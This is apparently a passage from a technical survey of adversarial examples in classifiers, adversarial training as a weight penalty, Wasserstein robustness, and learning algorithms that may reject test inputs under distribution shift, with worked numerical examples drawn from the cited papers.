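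Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 networks with different robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when strong attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, but the decline was uneven. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, deer had the lowest ratio of any class, at 80, and some of the samples for that class looked like deer.

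They argue that the more directions a set extends in, the closer it lies to any other image. In their simplified model, a set with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions contributes (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. With D = 3,072, this contribution is about 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060. On this view, the set's high dimension causes the fragility.

The correlation doesn't establish that lowering this dimension makes networks more robust, because Salvatore and colleagues compared existing networks, none of which had been trained to lower it. Steep responses to pixel changes could cause both fragility and a high participation ratio, because they make a network easy to fool and also let the search stop close to its starting noise. This would also explain why the search traveled farther in networks with lower ratios. A better test would reduce the dimension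 directly and see whether robustness improves.

### Errors among the data

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), cited by Salvatore and colleagues, found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself. In an earlier experiment discussed by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions as the classes and also found adversarial examples on the spheres.

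In high dimensions, small perturbations can cause errors even in an accurate classifier. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of a sphere in 500 dimensions. Even if all the errors are gathered into one round cap, which keeps them as far as possible from the rest of the sphere, half of all points lie within about 0.10 radii of an error. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, increases this distance only to 0.17 radii. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 radii apart.

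Missing data may still explain these errors. The points lie inside the training support, but the data around them may have been too sparse to determine the prediction, since Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that the spheres were undersampled.

### Patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a more direct challenge. Shamir and colleagues describe a simplified version of their main experiment with two classes, cats and guacamole:

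1. Train a network on ordinary photographs.
2. Change each training photograph slightly, so that the network assigns it to the other class.
3. Label each changed photograph with that other class, although it looks the same as before.
4. Train a new network from scratch on only the changed photographs and their new labels.

In the new training set, every picture that looks like a cat is labeled "guacamole", and every picture that looks like guacamole is labeled "cat". The network trained on this set still classified ordinary test photographs with good accuracy.

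Ilyas and colleagues explain this with *non-robust features*. These are patterns that predict the class in real photographs, but people don't notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. The attack adds the other class's patterns to each photograph. The new network learns these patterns and then finds them in ordinary photographs.

Such a feature can make even an optimal model fragile. For example, let y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let x1 equal y plus noise of standard deviation 1, and let x2 equal 0.1y plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.02. The Bayes-optimal score is 2x1 + 500x2. At (1, 0.1) the score is 52, and lowering x2 by 0.2 changes it to −48, which flips the predicted class. More data from the same distribution would not shrink the weight on x2, because that weight is already optimal.

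In this example, the model has correctly learned the relation between inputs and outcomes. When x2 is −0.1 in natural data, y is almost always −1. The adversary breaks that relation by changing x2 without changing the class a person would assign. This is concept shift rather than covariate shift.

Shamir and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation for the experiment. The first network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole, so the attack pushes cats down and guacamole up. A new boundary that fits the moved images and their swapped labels could end up close to the old one. This explanation works only if the new boundary bends around the images. A flat boundary between the raised and lowered images would fit the new training set just as well, but it couldn't classify ordinary photographs because they lie on the boundary itself. Shamir and colleagues support their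 explanation with a diagram rather than a separate experiment, and they don't think it necessarily contradicts the one given by Ilyas and colleagues.

### Interference between features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an adversary can change many of them together.

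Suppose a network spreads 100 features evenly over 20 dimensions, so that two features typically overlap by about 0.2. Changing 99 of them by 0.05 each, with signs chosen to match their overlaps with the remaining target feature, moves the input by only 0.5 but shifts the target feature by about 1.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In these small models, superposition and vulnerability therefore seem to affect each other.

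The evidence from a realistic network is weaker. For an ImageNet classifier, Gorton and Lewis could change robustness but not superposition, which they could estimate only indirectly. They trained a second network to reconstruct the classifier's internal activity from a small number of features. Its reconstructions were more accurate for more robust classifiers, which probably indicates less superposition. In the last layer, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as expected from interference, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

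Gaps in the training data may also contribute to this kind of fragility, because the combination of features that the adversary activates may almost never occur in training, even though each feature is common. But the overlaps come from fitting many features into limited space, and a network could have them even where its training data are dense.

### How much missing data can explain

Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks. If leftover random weights were the main cause of these examples, they would usually fail to transfer, because networks with independent starting weights have unrelated leftover weights. In 752 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main problem their model leaves open. Non-robust features explain it more easily, because different networks can learn the same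 patterns from similar data.

Missing data also do not make every model fragile. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. If the training data lie in a flat subspace, moving an input a distance z perpendicularly off the subspace adds z² to its squared distance from every training example, so the nearest example stays the same however large z is. In the experiments with circles, a nearest-neighbor classifier was almost perfectly accurate on the examples that fooled the networks. A custom attack did fool such a classifier on handwritten digits, but the altered digits began to look like the class the classifier predicted.

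Low density therefore best explains arbitrary responses in directions that the data never cover, and it can also explain errors in sparse regions inside the support. It does not explain why a network relies on faint patterns that reliably predict the label in its training data. None of these experiments measures how much each cause contributes in a large network. Training on perturbed images with their original labels could reduce both kinds of fragility, because it supplies examples off the data manifold and weakens the link between the faint patterns and the label.

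## Adversarial training as regularisation, and what it leaves exposed

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the nearby input that gives the highest loss and keeps the original outcome. For a linear model, this is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the inputs, but it can't correct a weight that the training data don't determine. In the two-covariate example, the penalty makes the model more vulnerable to adversarial covariate shift.

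### From a worst perturbation to a penalty

Let β be any candidate weight vector. Its residual on a training example is y − xᵀβ. If the adversary moves the input by Δ, the residual changes by −Δᵀβ. The largest change that a move of size at most δ can produce is δ‖β‖*, where

‖β‖* = max of Δᵀβ over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1

is the *dual norm* of the norm that measures the move. The adversary can choose the sign of the change, so it always pushes the residual away from zero. The worst squared error is therefore

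(|y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖*)².

Suppose β is (3, 4) and δ is 0.1. If δ limits the Euclidean length of the move, the dual norm is also the Euclidean length, 5, so the worst move adds 0.5 to the absolute residual. If each covariate may move separately by up to 0.1, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so the worst move adds 0.7.

Writing e for the residual and averaging over the training examples gives

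average of e² + 2δ‖β‖* · (average of |e|) + δ²‖β‖*².

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the other two penalize large weights, much as two standard methods do. *Ridge regression* adds λ times the squared Euclidean length of β, which shrinks the weights but usually leaves them all nonzero. The *lasso* adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets some weights to zero. Adversarial training resembles ridge regression if δ limits the Euclidean length of the move, and the lasso if δ limits the change in each covariate separately.

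*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which the match is exact. If every outcome is positive, every covariate averages zero, and no prediction exceeds its outcome, then |e| equals y − xᵀβ, whose average is the mean outcome whatever β is. The penalty then depends on β only through its norm, so every solution is also a lasso or ridge solution for some λ. If the covariates are instead distributed symmetrically around zero, the match is approximate in large samples. In the paper's experiment on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten covariates, the lasso and the matching form of adversarial training gave almost the same weights across the range of penalty strengths.

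Part of the adversarial penalty scales with the average absolute residual, so noisier outcomes automatically lead to a stronger penalty. The lasso's standard guarantee requires the user to set λ in proportion to the noise, whose size is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for adversarial training with a radius that depends on the numbers of examples and covariates but not on the noise.

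### Two thresholds for the radius

When there are more covariates than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, if the n training inputs are linearly independent, the exact fit with the smallest dual norm solves the adversarial problem if and only if δ is at most

1/(n · max |αᵢ|),

where α is the vector that maximizes αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. At the other extreme, setting all weights to zero is a solution if and only if δ is at least

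‖Xᵀy‖ / Σ|yᵢ|.

A single training example, x = (1, 0) with y = 1, makes both thresholds easy to check. The constraint on α is |α| ≤ 1, so the best α is 1 and the first threshold is 1. The second is ‖(1, 0)‖/1, which is also 1. The loss itself leads to the same answer. For weights (b, 0) with b between 0 and 1, the worst absolute error is

1 − b + δb = 1 − (1 − δ)b.

This is lowest at b = 1 if δ is below 1 and at b = 0 if δ is above 1. The solution therefore jumps from a perfect fit to no fit as δ passes 1. Ridge regression on the same example gives b = 1/(1 + λ), which starts to shrink as soon as λ is positive.

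The thresholds usually differ when there is more than one example. For inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with outcomes 1 and 2, and moves measured by Euclidean distance, the thresholds are 0.56 and 0.75. Between those values, the solution is not zero but does not fit the data exactly.

If the training inputs are linearly independent and the model fits their outcomes exactly, adversarial training with Euclidean moves below the first threshold returns the smallest-norm fit, which is Liang's learned parameter θ0. Liang's results about where an adversary would move the inputs therefore apply unchanged to the adversarially trained model.

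The protection also depends on how the attack's size is measured. Ribeiro and colleagues bound how much an attack can raise the error of a smallest-norm fit. If the fit has the smallest Euclidean norm but the attack changes every covariate separately, their bound is larger by a factor of √p, where p is the number of covariates. With 10,000 covariates, that is a factor of 100.

### Wasserstein penalties

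Adversarial training limits how far each input can move, whereas a Wasserstein adversary is limited only in how far it moves inputs on average. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) uses the dual form of the Wasserstein problem to show when training against this adversary is also equivalent to adding a penalty.

For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the equivalence is exact. The adversary moves the inputs but not their labels, and W₁, the average distance moved, may be at most α. The worst average loss is then

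ordinary average loss + α‖β‖*.

The logistic loss never changes by more than the score does, so moving an input a distance d raises the loss by at most d‖β‖*. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a tiny share of the inputs very far into the region of confident errors, where the slope of the loss approaches its maximum. The same formula, with αL in place of α, holds for any loss whose slope approaches its maximum L far from the data.

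Squared loss has no maximum slope, so a W₁ adversary could make it infinite. Under a W₂ limit, the worst average squared loss with the original outcomes is

(√(average of e²) + α‖β‖*)².

This formula is exact and follows from the triangle inequality. If we measure the move by the largest change to any covariate, minimizing this loss gives the *square-root lasso*, an established method designed to work without knowing the noise level.

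For other smooth losses and for nonlinear models, Gao and colleagues prove only that, to first order, the worst average loss is the ordinary loss plus α times the typical size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. The error in this approximation shrinks faster than α. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which no input may move farther than α.

The approximation is poor when inputs can move far. Take a linear regression model with ‖β‖* = 1, a mean squared residual of 1 and an average absolute residual of 0.8. If each input can move by 0.1, the exact worst loss is 1.17 and the approximation gives 1.16. If each can move by 3, the exact value is 14.8 and the approximation gives 5.8. A gradient penalty is therefore of little use for judging the loss at inputs far from the training data.

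### Adversarial training for curves

A kernel method is a linear model applied to features computed from the inputs, possibly infinitely many of them, so it can fit curves. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb these features instead of the inputs. The worst squared error at an input is then

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the norm of the fitted function in the feature space. Finding the worst input perturbation for a curve is usually intractable, but this formula is exact. The researchers minimize it by solving a series of weighted ridge regressions, and they prove that it is an upper bound on the error from a corresponding range of input perturbations.

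They set δ in proportion to 1/√n and compared the method with kernel ridge regression, whose penalty they chose by cross-validation (testing several values on held-out parts of the training data). The table gives R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. A negative value means the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean. The attack could change each covariate by up to 0.1, and they compared predictions with the original outcomes.

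| Dataset | Adversarial, no attack | Ridge, no attack | Adversarial, attacked | Ridge, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution and mortality | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| US crime rates | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Wine ratings | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 | −0.16 |

Adversarial training matched ridge regression on ordinary data without a search for the penalty strength, and it did better under attack on all five datasets. The gap on the pollution data is uncertain because that dataset covers only 60 places. The method still needed some tuning, since the researchers chose the kernel's width by cross-validation.

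More protection eventually reduced accuracy without an attack. With a fixed feature-space radius of 0.1, R² on the abalone data rose to 0.30 under attack but fell to 0.38 without one. Training directly on perturbed inputs hardly helped, with R² between −0.14 and −0.11 under the same attack. The researchers suggest that the feature-space version does better because it is easier to optimize.

On simulated curves, test error fell at least as fast with more data under ridge regression as under adversarial training in all eight comparisons. The gap was largest for a curve with jumps. With one of the kernels, the error on that curve shrank as n^(−0.37) under adversarial training and n^(−0.63) under ridge regression, where n is the number of training examples. At those rates, a hundred times as much data would divide the error by about 5.5 under adversarial training and 18 under ridge regression.

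### What the penalty leaves exposed

None of these attacks tests extrapolation, because they move the covariates only slightly and keep the outcomes the same. The two-covariate example shows how different the result can be with large moves and new outcomes.

The second weight has no effect on the training residuals, so it enters the adversarial loss only through ‖β‖*. With Euclidean moves, or moves of each covariate separately, any nonzero second weight increases this norm. Adversarial training therefore sets the weight to exactly 0 at any positive radius, although its true value is 1.

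(The result is different if δ limits the sum of the changes to all covariates. The dual norm is then the largest absolute weight, so a second weight smaller than the first costs nothing. The data and the penalty together still leave it undetermined.)

Setting an undetermined weight to 0 is the right choice if the outcome doesn't depend on that covariate. Suppose the true parameter is (1, 0), and gradient descent starts the second weight at a random value of 0.7 and leaves it there. A covariate shift with W₂ ≤ 3 could then raise the expected loss from 1 to 5.4. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.1 would limit that loss to 1.1, much as an L2 penalty shrinks the leftover random weights in two-layer networks.

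In the running example, however, the outcome does depend on x2. The formula for the worst case under covariate shift looks almost the same as the one for carried outcomes. With the original outcomes, the worst squared loss under a W₂ limit of ρ is

(√(average of e²) + ρ‖β‖)².

With fresh outcomes, the residual that the adversary can increase is xᵀ(θ* − β), and the worst expected loss is

(√(average of (xᵀ(θ* − β))²) + ρ‖θ* − β‖)² + 1,

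where 1 is the noise variance. To protect against the first adversary, a learner shortens β. To protect against the second, the learner has to bring β closer to θ*.

The next table applies both measures to the example, assuming unlimited training data and a standard normal x1. Adversarial training limits the Euclidean length of input changes. The third column gives the largest change in the prediction that an input change of length 1 can cause.

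| Training radius δ | Weights | Largest change in prediction | Expected loss on training distribution | Worst expected loss, covariate shift with W₂ ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (smallest-norm fit) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | (0.92, 0) | 0.92 | 1.01 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.52, 0) | 0.52 | 1.23 | 15.5 |
| 0.9 | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 28.5 |
| True parameter | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

As the radius grows, the predictions become more stable, but the worst-case loss under covariate shift rises. At δ = 0.9, the model predicts 0 for every input, so no perturbation can change its predictions, but an adversary who shifts the inputs can raise its expected loss to 28.5. The true parameter is the most sensitive to small perturbations, yet it is the only one in the table that covariate shift can't harm. A test of robustness to small perturbations can therefore rank models in the opposite order from a test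 of accuracy under extrapolation.

Adversarial training for classification has the same limit. With labels of +1 and −1, the worst perturbation lowers each example's margin (the label times the score) by δ‖β‖*. The second weight again stays at 0. Shrinking the first weight makes the model less overconfident, but even halving it would lower the predicted probability at (5, −15) only from 99.3% to 92%, which is still far too high.

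### When a smaller penalty is better

The table shows that more regularization is not always safer when test data may differ from training data, contrary to common intuition. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows that under covariate shift the best ridge penalty can even be negative.

A negative penalty lengthens the weight vector instead of shrinking it. The ridge solution is

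(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n,

which still makes sense for slightly negative λ if the covariates outnumber the examples, with a suitable form of the inverse. This can help because a smallest-norm fit already shrinks the weights. With p covariates, n examples and training inputs spread evenly in all directions, the fit recovers on average only a fraction n/p of θ* along its own direction. A negative penalty undoes some of this shrinkage, at the price of more variance.

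Patil and colleagues analyze very large problems with a fixed ratio φ = p/n. Under covariate shift alone, they prove that the best penalty is never negative if φ is below 1. For φ above 1 and training inputs spread evenly in all directions, the best penalty is negative if

(test variance along θ*) / (average test variance) > 1 + (φ/(φ − 1))³ · σ²/‖θ*‖²,

where σ² is the noise variance. In other words, the test inputs have to vary more along the true weight vector than in other directions, because errors from shrinkage then do more damage. The advantage also has to outweigh the noise, which a negative penalty amplifies.

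One of their examples has φ = 1.5, a noise variance of 0.01 and a true weight vector with a squared length of 0.5. The test inputs vary about 1.67 times as much along θ* as on average. The condition holds because this ratio exceeds the right-hand side, which is 1 + 27 × 0.01/0.5, or 1.54. With a noise variance of 0.02, the right-hand side would be 2.08 and the condition would fail.

The best penalty depends more on the direction of the true weights, θ*, than on whether there is a shift. If θ* is equally likely to point in any direction, the best penalty on average is φσ²/α², where α² is the expected squared length of θ*. This penalty is positive and doesn't depend on the test distribution, so a user could tune it on ordinary held-out data.

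Patil and colleagues also predicted the values of handwritten digits and removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits, 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. Selecting test images by their outcome can also change the distribution of y given x, so this experiment doesn't isolate covariate shift.

A negative penalty wouldn't fix the running example. With x1 of variance 1, ridge regression gives weights of (1/(1 + λ), 0). At λ = −0.2 the weights are (1.25, 0), so the first is too large and the second is still 0. Lengthening the weight vector helps in high dimensions because the fitted vector points partly along θ* in directions the data don't cover, but here the missing part of θ* is perpendicular to the fitted vector.

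### The cost of preparing for the worst

Worst-case training can also fail because the real shift is milder than the one the learner prepared for. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound a model's excess loss on one particular target distribution, rather than on the worst distribution. For training against all distributions within W₁ distance r of the training data, their bound is the sum of

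- L times the distance from the target distribution to the nearest distribution within the radius, where L is the maximum slope of the loss;
- a penalty, equal to the most that any shift within the radius can raise the loss of the best model for the training distribution;
- terms that don't depend on r.

Increasing r reduces the first term and raises the second. At r = 0, as in ordinary training, the penalty vanishes and the first term is L times the full size of the shift. The bound requires the loss and its slope to be bounded, so it covers squared loss only when the data and the weights are bounded.

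A model with a smaller bound isn't necessarily better than one with a larger bound. Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a one-weight model that predicts wz from a covariate z. The outcome is always 1, every training input is z = 1, and the loss is the absolute error |1 − wz|. The robust objective is |1 − w| + rw, the same function as in the single-example check above. For any r below 1, robust training therefore chooses w = 1, as ordinary training does.

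They compare this approach with *robust satisficing*, in which the learner accepts a slightly higher training loss and then minimizes how fast the loss can grow with the size of the shift. In the one-weight example, accepting an extra loss of 0.6 gives w = 0.4. If the covariate shifts to z = 2, the error is 0.2, compared with 1 under ordinary training. If it shifts to z = 0.5, the error is 0.8, compared with 0.5. The smaller weight reduces the error when z is negative or above about 1.43 and increases it in between, including at the original input.

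Which method has the better bound depends on what the learner knows about the shift. If the learner knows its size but not its direction, training against the worst distribution within that distance has the better bound, because the radius is then just large enough to include the target distribution. If the learner knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can have the better bound.

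Knowing the direction of the shift matters because hedging against the worst one carries a penalty. Apart from sampling error, the penalty for worst-case training exceeds that for robust satisficing by at least the difference between the loss under the worst shift within the radius and the loss under the shift the learner expects. This difference is small if the expected shift is close to the worst one, but it can be large if the real shift misses the worst direction.

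In the running example, suppose the real shift adds 3 to every x1 and leaves x2 at 0. This shift is as large as the one that raised the smallest-norm model's expected loss to 10, but that model's weight on x1 is correct, so its loss stays at 1. The model trained with a radius of 0.5 has a weight of 0.52 on x1, and its loss rises to 3.3. Adversarial training protected the model against small perturbations but made it worse under a shift that did not affect the smallest-norm model.

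Real shifts are especially likely to miss the worst direction when there are many covariates. Suppose a model has 200 covariates and an error direction of length 1. Moving every training input a distance of 3 along that direction raises the excess loss from 0 to 9. Moving them the same distance in a random direction raises it by only 0.045 on average (9/200). If shifts are typically random, preparing for the worst one may reduce accuracy by much more than the shift itself would have. But if an adversary chooses the direction, the loss can still rise by 9.

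## Guarantees when test inputs are arbitrary

If an adversary can choose any test inputs, a learner that must answer all of them can't guarantee a low error rate. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that a guarantee is possible if the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before answering and may decline to answer some of them. In their main setting, labels are 0 or 1 and have no noise. One true classifier, from a known class such as all intervals on a line, determines the labels of both the training and the test inputs.

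### Why no learner can answer everything

In a noise-free version of the two-covariate example, y is 1 if x1 + c·x2 is positive and 0 otherwise. The training data can't determine c, so the rules with c = 1 and c = −1 both fit them. At (1, −3), the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 1. If the adversary sends only this input, either fixed answer is wrong every time under one of the two rules, and a coin flip is wrong half the time. Seeing the test input in advance would not help, because it has no label.

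The problem remains even where training and test inputs overlap. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one ordinary input in a thousand. An adversary who finds one of these inputs can submit it every time, which raises the error rate to 100%. Methods based on density ratios avoid this by assuming a limit on how much more common any input can be in testing than in training.

### Few errors on test inputs, few refusals on ordinary ones

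Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the test inputs. The learner returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. In *PQ learning*, as Goldwasser and colleagues define it, two rates must add up to at most ε with high probability, whatever P and Q are:

- the error rate on Q, which is the probability that a test input lies in S and h misclassifies it;
- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that an ordinary input lies outside S.

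A learner can avoid all errors by rejecting every input, or avoid all rejections by answering every input, so it is easy to keep either the error rate or the rejection rate low by itself.

The definition limits rejections on P because no useful limit on Q is possible in general. If the test inputs are all unlike the training inputs, the learner may have to reject every one. But the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If an adversary replaces 20% of the inputs and the learner rejects 3% of ordinary ones, it rejects at most 23% of the test inputs.

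The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all test inputs, including rejected ones. With an error rate of 5%, a learner that answers only one test input in ten could be wrong on half of its answers.

### The algorithm on an interval

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among all classifiers in the class that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
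3. If it disagrees on no more than a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which the two classifiers disagree, and return to step 2.

Suppose the true classifier labels inputs inside some interval positive and all others negative. The training data have positives at 4 and 5 and negatives at 0, 1, 8 and 9, and h is the interval from 4 to 5. The ten test inputs are 0.5, 2, 3, 4.2, 4.5, 6, 6.5, 7, 8.5 and 8.8. With ε at 10%, the algorithm first finds the interval from 2 to 7, which also fits the training data but disagrees with h on five test inputs. It rejects the two stretches where the intervals differ. No interval that fits the training data disagrees with h on the other five test inputs, so the algorithm stops, and its answers on those five are correct whatever the true interval is.

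A second case shows why the learner has to see the test inputs. The training inputs are 0, 1, 2, ..., 9, and all are negative. The natural h is negative everywhere, but a positive interval could lie in any one of the nine gaps. Of 100 test inputs, 60 lie between 6 and 7, and each of the other gaps contains five. With ε at 5%, the algorithm finds an interval that covers the 60, rejects them, and then stops, because an interval in any other gap covers only five. At most five of its answers are wrong.

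Each of the 60 inputs looks ordinary on its own, with negative training inputs close by on both sides, and only their number is suspicious. A learner that had to choose S in advance would have to reject every gap, because the adversary could put all the test inputs into any gap the learner accepted. The learner would then also reject nearly all future ordinary inputs.

### How fast the guarantee improves

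The error bound holds because the true classifier is one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, so the true classifier doesn't either.

The algorithm never rejects a training input, and each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. A rejection rule that uses so few classifiers and rejects none of the n training inputs is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rejection rate is at most of order d/(nε), where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2 because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

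A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rejections. The two limits are equal when both are about √(d/n). For intervals, the full formula limits each rate to about 7.6% with 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs, and to 0.9% with a million of each. Without a shift, the error of ordinary learning shrinks as d/n, so halving it takes about twice the data instead of four times. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for every d there is some class on which no method can beat the slower rate.

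The guarantee also holds against an adversary that knows the training data, the fitted classifier and the learner's code. This adversary sees a set of ordinary test inputs and replaces as many as it likes. The learner then chooses S. The same bound applies to both the errors on the altered set and the rejections among the inputs the adversary left alone.

Label noise weakens these guarantees. If even the best classifier in the class has error rate η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

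Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. The adversary took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 near-copies by slightly changing a single pixel. These copies made up half the test set. The learner trained a second model to tell ordinary inputs from test inputs and rejected any input that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. A standard method that decides what to reject without looking at the test inputs did very well when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters but failed on the copies.

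### Which classes have efficient algorithms

Rejectron depends on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset, even one that no classifier fits perfectly. This problem is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. Kalai and Kanade showed that it is enough to have a *reliable learner*, which must almost never give a false positive and, within that limit, should miss few positives.

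The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first splits the inputs by the class that h predicts. In the part predicted 0, it labels all test inputs 1, keeps the true labels of the training inputs, and runs the reliable learner. This finds a region with many test inputs and very few ordinary ones. The algorithm rejects that region and repeats the search. It then does the same in the part predicted 1, but labels the test inputs 0.

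The initial split matters in the four-point example, where the training inputs are u and −u and the extra test inputs are v and −v. A line through the origin puts opposite points on opposite sides, so it can't separate the training pair from the extra pair. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate the two.

Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. PQ learning is therefore probably harder than ordinary learning and easier than learning with arbitrary noise. Parity functions, which equal 1 if an odd number of the bits on some list are 1, are an easy case. Their values at the training inputs determine their values at all sums of training inputs, so the learner can label those sums and reject all other inputs. In the two-covariate example, the same rule would reject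 every input with a nonzero x2. Conjunctions, which are positive if all the bits on a list are 1, are easy to learn without a shift. But an efficient PQ learner for them would solve the long-open problem of learning DNF formulas, which are positive if at least one of several conjunctions is.

Faster algorithms assume that the ordinary inputs have a convenient distribution, such as a normal one, but still allow any test distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its error on the test set must be low, and if there is no shift, it must accept with high probability. One version compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k covariates. If the test moments match the ordinary ones, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and predicts with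 its sign. This works when every classifier in the class lies between two degree-k polynomials that are close together on ordinary inputs, because matching moments keep the two polynomials close on the test inputs.

A few extreme inputs can break a moment-matching requirement. Suppose a covariate has mean 0 and variance 1, and one test input in 10,000 has the value 1,000. The average square rises from 1 to about 101, so the learner rejects the other 9,999 inputs as well. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) checks only whether some squared polynomial has a much higher average on the test inputs than on unshifted ones. If so, the test inputs in the region where it is largest are almost all shifted, so the algorithm removes that region and checks again. This yields the first efficient PQ learners for several function classes, and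 a test that accepts small shifts.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* by checking inputs predicted positive separately from those predicted negative, as Slice-and-Dice does. The table gives running times for PQ learning with p covariates.

| True classifier | Ordinary inputs | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
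| Parity function | Any distribution | Polynomial in p | Kalai and Kanade |
| Linear classifier, no label noise | Normal | p^O(log 1/ε) | Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan |
| Decision tree of size s | Random bits | p^O(log(s/ε)) | Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan |
| Function of a fixed number of linear classifiers, fixed ε | Log-concave, such as normal | Polynomial in p | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| DNF formula of size s, fixed ε | Random bits | p^O(log² s) | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
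| Conjunction | Any distribution | At least as hard as learning DNF formulas | Kalai and Kanade |

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms for learning neural networks when the learner may reject a whole test set. The algorithms handle regression, but all of them need conditions on the training distribution, and the fastest covers only networks with one hidden layer.

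Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without assumptions on the training distribution, learning with the option to reject a whole test set is as hard as learning with the option to reject individual inputs, up to polynomial factors. A learner that rejects a test set has in effect distinguished the test distribution from the training distribution, and their method uses this to decide which inputs to reject. Whole-set rejection is therefore also hard for linear classifiers when the training distribution is arbitrary. The difficulty disappears if, before seeing the test set, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. Liang's regression learner similarly benefited from new outcomes at well-chosen inputs.

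### Streams and sequences of decisions

In many applications, inputs arrive one at a time and the learner can't wait for a complete test set. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) models this case. Clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary may inject arbitrary inputs among them, and the learner never finds out which inputs were injected. The learner sees the true label after each round. It is penalized for every wrong prediction, but for abstaining only when the input is clean.

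Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, worked out how few of each are possible over T rounds. If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can limit its mistakes to

d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3)

and its expected abstentions on clean inputs to 2T/β, for any positive β. For intervals, a million rounds and β = T, that means at most 96 mistakes and an average of at most two clean abstentions, however many inputs the adversary injects.

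The method tracks how much uncertainty remains among the classifiers that fit the labels so far. The learner abstains if both possible labels would leave a lot of uncertainty. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so every mistake reduces the uncertainty by a constant factor.

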